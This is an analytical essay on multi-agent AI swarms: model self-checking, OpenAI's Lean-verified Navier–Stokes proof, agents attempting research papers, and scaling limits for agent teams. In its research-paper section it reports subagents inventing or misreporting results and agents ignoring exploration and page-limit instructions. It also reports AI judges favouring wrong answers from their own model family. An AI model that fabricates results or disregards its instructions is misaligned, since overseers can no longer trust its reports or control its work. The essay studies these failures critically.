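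A related problem is self-preference, which *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines as a model's tendency to favour its own responses when it acts as a judge. Lu and colleagues found a version of this among 37 models on nine sets of problems. The better a model was at solving problems, the more readily it accepted wrong answers from itself or other models in its family. This can happen without the model recognising its own work. Across pairs of different models, a checker also accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions resembled those it was checking.

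### A different model

So the checker should be a different model, and in Lu and colleagues' experiments checkers from another family produced the largest gains on average. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, studied one pair of models in more detail. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of 100 olympiad problems. Three reviewers then checked the same solutions, and Gemini revised each one that a reviewer rejected.

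| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 41 | 18 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b, from OpenAI | 27 | 1 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, which can solve almost none of the problems | 2 | 0 | 52 |

Gemini caught the most errors, but it also rejected a third of its own right answers, the opposite of self-preference. This did little damage only because Gemini usually repeated its answer despite the criticism. The three times it changed a right answer, the new one was wrong. Its overall gain of six could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two better reviewers. The gain of 12 with gpt-oss is statistically significant.

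For choosing among many attempts, though, the ranking is reversed, because a larger share of the answers Gemini accepted were right. Gemini accepted 41 of its own answers, of which 34 (83%) were right, while the reviewer from OpenAI accepted 72, of which 51 (71%) were right. (Tanveer could not read 16% of the OpenAI reviewer's reviews and counted them as acceptances, which may have lowered its percentage.) A swarm with hundreds of attempts can discard a third of its right answers and still have plenty left, whereas an agent with a single answer has nothing left if that answer is wrongly rejected. This result comes from one pair of models on 100 problems and does not overturn Lu and colleagues' average, but it is a reason for a swarm's designer to measure how often the answers a checker accepts are right before assuming that a different model will be better.

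Tanveer's comparison also doesn't account for token use. Solving a problem and having gpt-oss review the solution took 3,511 tokens, compared with 668 for a solution alone. Five attempts and a vote would have used about as many tokens, and the experiment doesn't show which approach would have done better.

### A fresh context

Starting a new conversation takes less effort than bringing in a second model, and Friedman's reason for doing it is plausible: a forked reviewer inherits the author's arguments. But the measured benefit is small so far. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) inserted five errors into each of 30 samples (code, documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The scores combine the share of inserted errors that the model found with the share of its reported errors that were real.

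| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Score |
|---|---|
| New conversation, only the finished work | 28.6% |
| New conversation, with the original instructions | 23.8% |
| Original conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Original conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new conversation clearly worked better than a second review in the old one, but its lead over a single review in the old one could be chance. Song first reported that lead as significant too, but withdrew the claim after excluding a run whose records nobody could verify. The test may also understate the benefit of a new conversation, because Song inserted the errors deliberately and the old conversation therefore probably lacked the arguments for them that worried Friedman. Claude missed more than two-thirds of the errors in every condition.

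### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

How much checking helps depends on the task. Filling in a Sudoku takes a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and maths. It helped less on questions of fact, because a checker that doesn't know the answer has no other way to test it. This may be why voting did so poorly on Colombian law. If all fifteen models share a misconception about a statute, comparing their answers won't reveal it, but having one model look up the statute might.

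Developers can also train a model to check answers. They take problems with known answers, have a model attempt each one many times, mark every attempt right or wrong, and train a verifier to predict the mark. Lu and colleagues cite such work going back to 2021. Other methods train the solver. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* describes SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns, and S²R, which trains both checking and correction. All of these can lower the rate of false acceptances. But training a verifier requires known answers, so it is easiest for tasks that already have an outside check. It is much less certain how well verifiers work on unfamiliar kinds of problems, such as judging whether a game is fun.

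Unlike models that only answer questions, agents can also check their work by running something. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 runs of single agents on command-line tasks. Checking made up at most 14% of what the agents wrote, and most of it came near the end. No run succeeded without any checking. Among the third of runs with the least checking, 36% succeeded, compared with 74% among the third with the most. Checking probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since a run that is going well is more likely to produce something worth checking.

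Having separate agents do the checking was not enough to fix this. Shen and colleagues tried six kinds of team on the same tasks, and all six wasted steps two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something an agent had already tried.

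## A theorem with a proof checker and research papers without one

A program can check a mathematical proof more completely than almost any other large piece of work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a swarm of about 10,000 agents had settled a famous open problem, and a program confirmed the theorem. Earlier that summer, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reported that agents had failed at two research projects for which no such program exists.

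### The Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The official statement has four versions: A and B state that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and C and D that it can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex forms that gets thinner and faster until its speed becomes infinite, although the total energy stays finite.

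On 1 September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. It set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and some easier ones. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had recently begun training and calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message the others in their group. Different groups received different versions of each problem. For example, some tried to prove that a fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

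One of the easier problems was the same question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that smooths a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached a solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

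People did part of the orchestrator's job. They chose the problems, decided after the Euler result that Navier–Stokes was the most promising, and switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model partway through. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution had received this kind of guidance. OpenAI does not report how often people stepped in, so it is hard to tell how far the agents would have got without them.

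The agents also had published mathematics to build on. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine infinitely many layers, each well behaved on its own, into a solution that breaks down. But combining the layers could make the outside force irregular, so their results fell short of the prize problem. OpenAI's agents appear to have added the step of keeping the force smooth.

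Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, whose work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic lay behind the rumour, has asked whether their private Codex material played a role. According to the article, OpenAI denies having seen their work but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products improved its models.

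### What the agents wrote and what it cost

OpenAI counts 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages for Navier–Stokes. Averaged over 10,000 agents, that makes

130 billion / 10,000 = 13 million tokens per agent,

2.7 million / 10,000 = 270 messages per agent.

These averages are rough, because OpenAI moved agents onto the problem partway through and does not say how many took part in total. However many there were, the agents wrote about 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book, for every message they sent, so they evidently did most of their work alone. If all 10,000 ran for the full 88 hours, each sent a message about every 20 minutes. Thirteen million tokens would fill a million-token context window 13 times, so the agents almost certainly compacted or dropped most of what they wrote.

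OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters, according to Axios, and Sébastien Bubeck, one of the company's mathematicians, gave an estimate of several million. Willison supplies a figure to compare this with. OpenAI used about 300 billion output tokens on all the problems together, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. That is $50 per million tokens, so the Navier–Stokes part comes to

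130,000 million tokens × $50 per million = $6.5 million,

or $650 per agent. The match with Bubeck's estimate is loose. The list price may include a profit, the internal model may be more expensive to run than Astra, and the calculation leaves out input tokens. Still, it makes the reported cost believable.

The Euler run was far smaller. Its 100 agents cost about $37,000 by the same calculation, assuming they wrote at the same speed as the others. OpenAI decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes because of their result.

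### Whether it took 10,000 agents

Noam Brown does not know whether OpenAI needed so many agents. According to Understanding AI, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents costs so much. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* quotes him calling the run a "very expensive process", though he expects such costs to fall.

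Without a comparison, Brown's estimate that the multi-agent method deserves less than 10% of the credit is an informed guess. He was not promoting his own field when he credited the model, although OpenAI does benefit from attention to its next model. The causes would be hard to separate even in hindsight, because during the run the model improved and the agents received the Euler solution and other groups' insights.

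His figure also depends on what the swarm is being credited with. If Toby Ord's estimate of λ for GPT-5.6 Sol, between 0.5 and 0.7, applied here too, a thousand agents would have taken 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, and used a third to a half of the tokens. A single agent would have taken between one and six years, though nobody has shown that it would have found the proof at all. If it could have, the swarm did little to make the proof possible, and its main contribution was getting it by 5 September.

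### What Lean checks

A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof. The checker rejects any step in the proof that does not follow from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved in the file. An author can leave a gap by writing the keyword "sorry", or assume something by adding an axiom, but a reader can search for both.

Proving theorems with a proof checker suits a swarm because the checker applies the same standard whoever wrote the proof. An agent cannot get a bad step accepted by arguing for it well, nor can ten thousand copies that share a misconception get it accepted by agreeing with each other. The checker also almost never accepts a wrong proof, which is necessary for picking one right answer from many attempts.

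However, OpenAI mentions Lean only for the last 17 hours. It does not explain how the agents decided which of each other's arguments to trust during the 88 hours before that. Its account is therefore good evidence that the theorem is true, but it provides little information about how well copies check one another.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean is the problem they meant. If OpenAI's statement had left out the requirement that the outside force be smooth, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of an easier theorem, closer to what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already proved.

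Checking that a theorem is stated correctly takes much less work than reading its proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which concerns the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked that the roughly million-line Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said they were satisfied but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

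### A correct theorem and an unchecked paper

A proof in Lean can also differ from the written proof that it is supposed to translate. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this first with a school-level example, the claim that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1.

They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factored the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. This factorisation fails at x = 0, where it gives −1 instead of 1. Astra instead returned a proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

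Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean code also prove different bounds on a term involving pressure, using different arguments. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that anything in the written proof is wrong. They argue that the paper should go through the same review as any other, because Lean has checked the theorem and not the paper. If an agent in a swarm builds on the paper's m + 4 estimate, it is relying on a result that Lean never verified.

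They also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This worst-case claim rules out a program that could guarantee that every translation is faithful, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code.

The theorem looks secure. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, who led the study, thinks the code contains a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The written version is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, and mathematicians have been working through it since September. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a further paper claiming that a fluid can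 break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that this proof depends on a numerical certificate that they have not yet released.

### Two research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents work that no tool like Lean can check. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they give an agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade what the agent writes as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

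The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that LLMs take on and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data.

Each question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The agent had six days, including a one-day extension, with $3,000 for tokens, further credit for renting chips, and full web access. It could start subagents, one of which acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form.

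The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People had to fix one bug in the harness but did not have to fix the experiments. Before the runs, nine of eleven colleagues who answered a survey had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

The research was poor. The authors gave the persona paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic data and gave up on them quickly. The persona agent had planned to spend up to 48 hours comparing three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The detector agent rejected six approaches in the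 first fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

Both agents also ignored instructions as the days went by. They broke the rules on how long to explore, and both exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified the papers at the conference. They used less than half of their token budgets.

### What the agents' own reviews missed

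The referee subagent found many of the same faults as the human graders.

| Paper | Human grader | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | The measures may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the style |
| Detector | A few failed attempts do not show that nothing works | Six failed statistics do not show that there is no advantage |
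| Detector | Little that is new | Mostly confirms what researchers already believed |

The reviews understated how serious these faults were. They listed the fatal ones alongside many small ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The verdict was usually "weak reject", which suggested that a few improvements might be enough, but the human graders saw nothing worth saving. In fifteen rounds the referee never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

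Even the referee's consistent rejections are hard to interpret. Both papers were bad, so a referee that could tell good papers from bad would have given the same verdicts as one that rejected everything. Distinguishing between the two would require testing the referee on some good papers as well.

Checking worked better on matters of fact. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent invented or misreported a result, and the orchestrator, which was instructed to double-check subagents' work, caught all five. It could compare a reported number with the experiment's records, but it had no record it could use to check whether the experiment had been worth running.

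The harness let either agent abandon a bad approach by starting subagents that had no record of the failed attempts and having them begin again from the question. The agents routinely used subagents for other purposes but rarely to start over.

### How far two papers can be trusted

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, on its Ultra setting, which coordinates several agents. This time, whenever the agent stopped early, the harness restarted it with a new review. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars going to writing. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the Opus agent had relied mostly on artificial shifts. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways, so OpenClaw alone is unlikely to explain the result.

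The sample is tiny. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them less open to another approach. They also co-authored the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the team that designed it are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. So that others can judge the results, they have published the reviews and as much of the other material as they can while one of the original papers remains private.

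The task may have encouraged weak papers, because the agents had to submit something and could not report that they had found no answer. Stronger models have come out since. Trial runs of Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning produced clearly worse papers than the final ones, which is some reason to expect further improvement. The study shows convincingly that these agents failed on these two questions, but how often a current model would fail on others is unknown.

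### Why the results differ

The two cases differ in nearly every respect besides Lean, so the difference in their results can't be attributed to Lean alone.

| | Navier–Stokes | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased, stronger than GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 4.8; GPT-5.6 Sol in the repeat |
| Agents | About 10,000 at once | One main agent with subagents |
| Tokens | About $6.5 million at list price | Up to $3,000 per paper |
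| Changes of direction | People moved agents and passed on insights | The agent decided |
| Test of success | Lean accepts a proof of a fixed statement | Experts judge the paper |

Money is probably not the main reason, since the Opus agents left most of their budget unspent. The fourth row may matter more. OpenAI's staff looked at the early results, abandoned most of the problems and gave the agents a new starting point. The agents in the other study failed at this kind of decision, even when reviews showed that something was wrong. If OpenAI had left the choice of problem to its agents, some of them might have spent the week on the wrong one.

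The form of the question also helped. Version C states that some smooth starting motion and some smooth force lead to a breakdown. One verified example settles it, however many of the 10,000 agents fail. The detector agent tried to establish the opposite kind of claim. If D₁ to D₆ are the six detectors it tried, then

D₁, D₂, …, D₆ all fail

does not imply that every possible detector fails. In a formal proof, Lean would have rejected that step, and no caveat would have changed the verdict. In a research paper, the agent could acknowledge the objection, soften a sentence and continue.

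Lean would not have helped with the other faults. It can't be used to check whether five personality traits are worth studying or whether a word list measures what the author intends. For Navier–Stokes, mathematicians had already decided that the question mattered and written down exactly what would count as an answer. Much of the work in research is choosing the question, designing the experiment and knowing when the evidence is good enough.

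By the first section's definitions, the failed papers point towards a capability limit, because the agents had permission to start over and the subagents and money to do so. But a better harness might still have helped, and two-thirds of the colleagues surveyed thought this was possible. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or had become fixed on their first approach.

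Not all AI research is this open-ended. The nine copies of Opus 4.6 that beat two human researchers got a score for every attempt, so they could tell at once whether an idea had worked. According to Understanding AI, the Microsoft and Berkeley experiment found that teams helped most on long tasks where agents can check their progress along the way. In the newsletter's view, AI research fits that description well. Research that aims to raise a known score does fit, but the two rejected papers were not that kind of research. Brown does not expect swarms to make AI research a hundred times faster any time soon, though he did not rule out a threefold speedup. If the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found are typical, most of that speedup would have to come from work that a program can score.

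## The same task with one, ten and a hundred agents

To find out what 10,000 agents add to a result, someone has to run the same problem with fewer, such as 1,000 or 100. OpenAI did not do this for Navier–Stokes because it was too expensive. Anthropic has begun to compare teams of different sizes on smaller tasks, and publishes the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that it releases with its major models.

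### Teams of three and five

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers two tasks. On BrowseComp, the search benchmark that Moonshot also used, Anthropic compared a single agent with a team of five. One agent led the team, but all five received the whole question, had the same tools and could message each other. Anthropic also tested an orchestrator that could only start subagents and wait for them all to return.

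| Arrangement | Token limit | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10 million | 84.3% |
| Five agents | 1 million each | 85.4% |
| Orchestrator with subagents | None for the orchestrator | 88.5% |

The team of five got about 14 more of the 1,266 questions right than the single agent, which could be luck. The orchestrator's lead of about 53 questions is probably real, but it may have come from the larger budget.

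The difference in speed was much bigger. The team of five took 20% as long as the single agent on average. To keep busy servers from distorting the comparison, Anthropic calculated the times from each agent's token counts:

time = input tokens / reading speed + output tokens / writing speed + time spent on tools,

with the same two speeds for every arrangement.

A fivefold speed-up from five agents would mean that they lost nothing to coordination, which is hard to believe when the team also used more tokens. The results for individual questions are more modest. The team was no faster than one agent on questions that earlier Claude models always answered correctly, and its median speed-up was about threefold on questions those models got right less than half the time. Long searches dominate the average, and the token limits may have exaggerated the team's advantage on them, because a single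 agent could work through 10 million tokens in a row while each team member could use at most 1 million.

The second task was ProgramBench, in which agents receive a compiled program and its documentation and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. Three agents, each with its own copy of the files, reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent. Later the two scores leveled off and met, so the team's programs ended up about as good as the single agent's. The team finished sooner but used more tokens.

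### From ten agents to a hundred

Anthropic tested larger teams with Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026. Understanding AI reports that going from one agent to ten brought the biggest improvement, and that further agents added much less. After two hours, a team of 100 agents was far ahead of teams of 10 and 30, but both smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, gave the standard explanation for this kind of pattern in 1967. He was writing about processors, but the argument works for agents too. Part of any job has to happen in sequence, and extra workers do nothing for that part. If s is the fraction of the work that nobody can divide, and N is the number of agents, Amdahl's law gives

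speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N).

Suppose one agent needs ten hours to repair the billing program. Nine hours go to repairs that agents can split perfectly, and one goes to the diagnosis and the final merge, which they cannot split, so s is 0.1. The last column gives the parallel exponent λ that would produce the same speed-up.

| Agents | Time | Speed-up | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 1 | – |
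| 10 | 1 hour 54 minutes | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1 hour 5 minutes | 9.2 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 1 hour 1 minute | 9.9 | 0.33 |

Going from one agent to ten saves about eight hours, and adding ninety more saves another 49 minutes. The job takes at least an hour, however many agents work on it.

The large team's apparent advantage depends on when we check. After 70 minutes, the hundred agents have finished the repair but the ten have not. After two hours, neither team is ahead. Similarly, in Anthropic's test, the largest team may have been the only one to finish most of its work by the two-hour mark.

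Amdahl's law also overestimates how much large teams speed up the work, because it assumes that the nine divisible hours divide perfectly and leaves out the time spent on duplicated repairs, merge conflicts and messages.

### What the speed costs

Toby Ord's exponent includes those losses without saying where they arise. Since N agents that finish N^λ times as fast each work for 1 / N^λ of the time, the total amount of work is

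N × (1 / N^λ) = N^(1 − λ)

times what one agent would have needed. At a λ of 0.6, 100 agents are 100^0.6 = 16 times as fast and do 100^0.4 = 6.3 times as much work in total.

| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 times as fast, 3.2 times the work | 4.0 and 2.5 | 5.0 and 2.0 |
| 100 | 10 times as fast, 10 times the work | 16 and 6.3 | 25 and 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 times as fast, 32 times the work | 63 and 16 | 126 and 7.9 |

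Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of GPT-5.6 Sol. Understanding AI reports this range without explaining his method, so it is hard to judge how reliable it is. Anthropic's results with teams of agents provide a rough check. A speed-up of 3 with five agents corresponds to a λ of log 3 / log 5 = 0.68, and a speed-up of 1.8 with three agents to log 1.8 / log 3 = 0.54. Both are within Ord's range, though they come from another company's model and from very small teams.

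Applying such a figure to a much larger swarm is risky. In the billing example, measuring ten agents would give a λ of 0.72, which implies that a thousand agents would be about 145 times as fast as one. They would be only 9.9 times as fast. The exponent also depends on the harness. With Cursor's first design for its browser project, 20 agents got about as much done as one to three, so λ was at most 0.37.

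This formula measures work as time spent by agents, which may not be proportional to what their tokens cost. A team that works longer in total might send fewer tokens because its conversations are shorter. In Anthropic's two tests, however, the teams used more tokens.

### A thousand agents and one hard statement

The largest team Anthropic has described since then had 1,000 agents. They wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, the language OpenAI used for Navier–Stokes. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A smaller team had already formalised the proof in September. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) compares the two runs.

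| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | About as good as Fable 5.1 | Early Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Help | A researcher and a platform for formalising mathematics | 47 lemmas from the first run and a list of 60 statements to prove |

The second run was nine times as fast, and it is tempting to credit the extra agents. But by Ord's formula, a much larger team should have done more work in total, and this one wrote a third as many tokens. The newer model, the ready-made lemmas or the list of statements must have saved a great deal. (At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for the model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), 2 billion tokens come to $80,000, leaving out input.)

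The run is more useful for showing what slows a big team down. One agent led 999 helpers. If the lead had spent one minute briefing each helper in turn, the last would have started after almost 17 hours. The Russian news article *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) describes how the lead avoided this. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up five database tables for tasks, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work, and then gave each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After about 27 minutes, it postponed 47 statements that looked too hard and moved nearly everyone to ten others, which took about 70 minutes. Helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and took them on without waiting for the lead.

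That left the hardest statement, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. The lead put about 750 helpers on it, and they broke it into 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. Agents could work on many of these at the same time, but a subtask ten levels down did not exist until they had split the pieces above it, one after another. They finished the statement 28.4 hours into the run, and Lean accepted the complete proof of the main theorem 18 minutes later. How quickly the team had proved the easier statements made no difference to the finishing time.

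When all of Anthropic's agents shared one machine, it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart. Anthropic removed that limit by using separate virtual machines and a shared database.

### Does a larger team solve harder problems?

The futurist Ramez Naam argued in October 2026 that extra agents help a group solve many problems sooner but do much less for its ability to solve harder ones. He also argued that the gain in ability shrinks very quickly as the group grows.

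Naam distinguishes several rates at which returns can shrink. Under a power law, output grows as the input raised to some exponent. With an exponent of 0.5, doubling the output takes four times the input, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024 times. Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount, such as five points on a test. Under sub-logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Naam thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns or worse. The Opus 5.5 test looks sub-logarithmic, because going from ten agents to a hundred added much less than going from one to ten.

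Test scores exaggerate the diminishing returns from adding agents because they stop at 100%. If one agent solves 70% of a set of tasks and ten agents solve 90%, a hundred agents can add at most ten percentage points, however capable they are. To measure what a large team adds on hard problems, we would need tasks that ten agents nearly always fail.

Naam also cites a figure from inside OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments scale with tokens as a power law, the exponent is about 0.1. But experiments also need chips and time, and a researcher might use extra tokens to design a better experiment rather than run another one. The figure is good evidence that tokens were not the scarcest input, but weaker evidence of how useful they were.

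### What models of AI research assume

His main target is forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up dramatically. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion*, by Eth and Davidson, argues that soon after such systems exist, people will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so software will improve much faster than it does today. In its illustrative model, as Naam describes it, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes a larger effect, in which doubling effective research labour at a given level of software makes the software improve about 2.6 times as fast.

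Eth and Davidson's assumption corresponds to an exponent of 1, and Chan and colleagues' to an exponent of log 2.6 / log 2 = 1.38. A hundredfold increase in labour would then make progress 100 times as fast under the first assumption and about 570 times as fast under the second, compared with 16 times at a λ of 0.6. Comparing 570 with 16 may be unfair, because "effective" labour could already exclude duplicated work. If a hundred agents counted as only 16 effective researchers, Chan and colleagues' assumption would make progress about 45 times as fast, which is less than a tenth of 570.

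Naam's evidence only partly addresses the forecasts. They depend on faster research, and he accepts that more agents can speed up many kinds of work. His stronger objection is that AI research will stall without conceptual breakthroughs that additional copies of the same model rarely find. He expects this, but admits there is less experimental data than he would like. Even without that objection, an exponent of 0.6 instead of 1 makes runaway acceleration considerably harder to achieve.

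Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes a different correction. Besides people, agents and computing power, research needs "parallelization technology", the means of dividing the work, coordinating it and putting the results together. The scarcer of the two sets the limit:

effective research = min(research inputs, what the parallelization technology can absorb).

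In Anthropic's 100-agent runs on one machine, for example, another 900 agents would have added nothing until Anthropic gave each agent its own machine. In this model, better tools raise the limit on a swarm, so no single exponent applies forever, but somebody has to develop those tools first. The linkpost *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological* lists Eth and Davidson's model among those that leave out such bottlenecks. It adds that the criticism does not apply to an economic boom in which robots take over physical work.

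### A task that only a team finished

The Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley paper of 17 September 2026 is the main evidence against Naam's view. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher than individual agents on certain benchmarks even when the individuals had plenty of time and resources, and the solo agent could not complete one task.

One computer could reproduce any team's run by working on the first agent's next step, then the second agent's, and so on. This would take longer but produce the same text, so running agents in parallel cannot make an impossible task possible. If a team succeeds where a single agent with enough time fails, the cause must be something else about how the team is set up.

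Separate contexts are one possible explanation, since an agent that works alone for days may lose track of what it was doing. But a harness can partly fix this without a team, as Moonshot's single agent on BrowseComp showed.

A group of agents can also outperform one agent through luck. If a solo agent finishes a task 5% of the time, at least one of ten separate attempts will finish it 40% of the time, with no teamwork. One agent given ten times as long may instead spend the extra time on its first bad idea, as the agents that wrote research papers did. A convincing test of teamwork would compare the team with the best of several separate attempts, using the same total number of tokens. When Kim and colleagues tried to match the budgets, their teams often lost even to a single attempt.

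There is some evidence that teams can do things a single agent doesn't manage, but little evidence that the number of agents is the reason. The Opus 4.8 orchestrator scored 88.5%, but with a much looser budget, so its result doesn't settle the question either.

### Waiting for a person

Amdahl's law also applies to the people who use the agents. Suppose the shop's owner insists on spending two hours reading the finished billing repair before letting it handle real money.

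| | One agent | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' work | 10 hours | 1 hour 5 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |
| Owner's review | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 12 hours | 3 hours 5 minutes | 3 hours 1 minute |

The job can now become at most four times as fast, down from almost ten. With a hundred agents, adding 900 more would save the owner about five minutes, while better tests that cut the review to half an hour would save 90 minutes.

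This assumes that the review always takes two hours, but agents that work faster usually also produce more to read. If one reviewer can check ten repairs a day and the agents make a hundred, the queue grows by ninety a day. The reviewer then has to let some through unread, hire help or ask the agents for less. Anthropic's staff are close to this point, judging by how long they would need just to read their agents' output. The Fermat team had no queue because Lean checked each proof, so nobody had to read it.

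Inside AI companies, review is only one of several possible bottlenecks. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the company's own measures did not show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period. In November, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was making Anthropic's AI research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. That estimate concerns a stronger, unreleased model. We can't calculate λ from these numbers, since the agents worked on many unrelated tasks, but they show that an organisation's speed can increase far less than its number of agents.

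### When finishing sooner is a new ability

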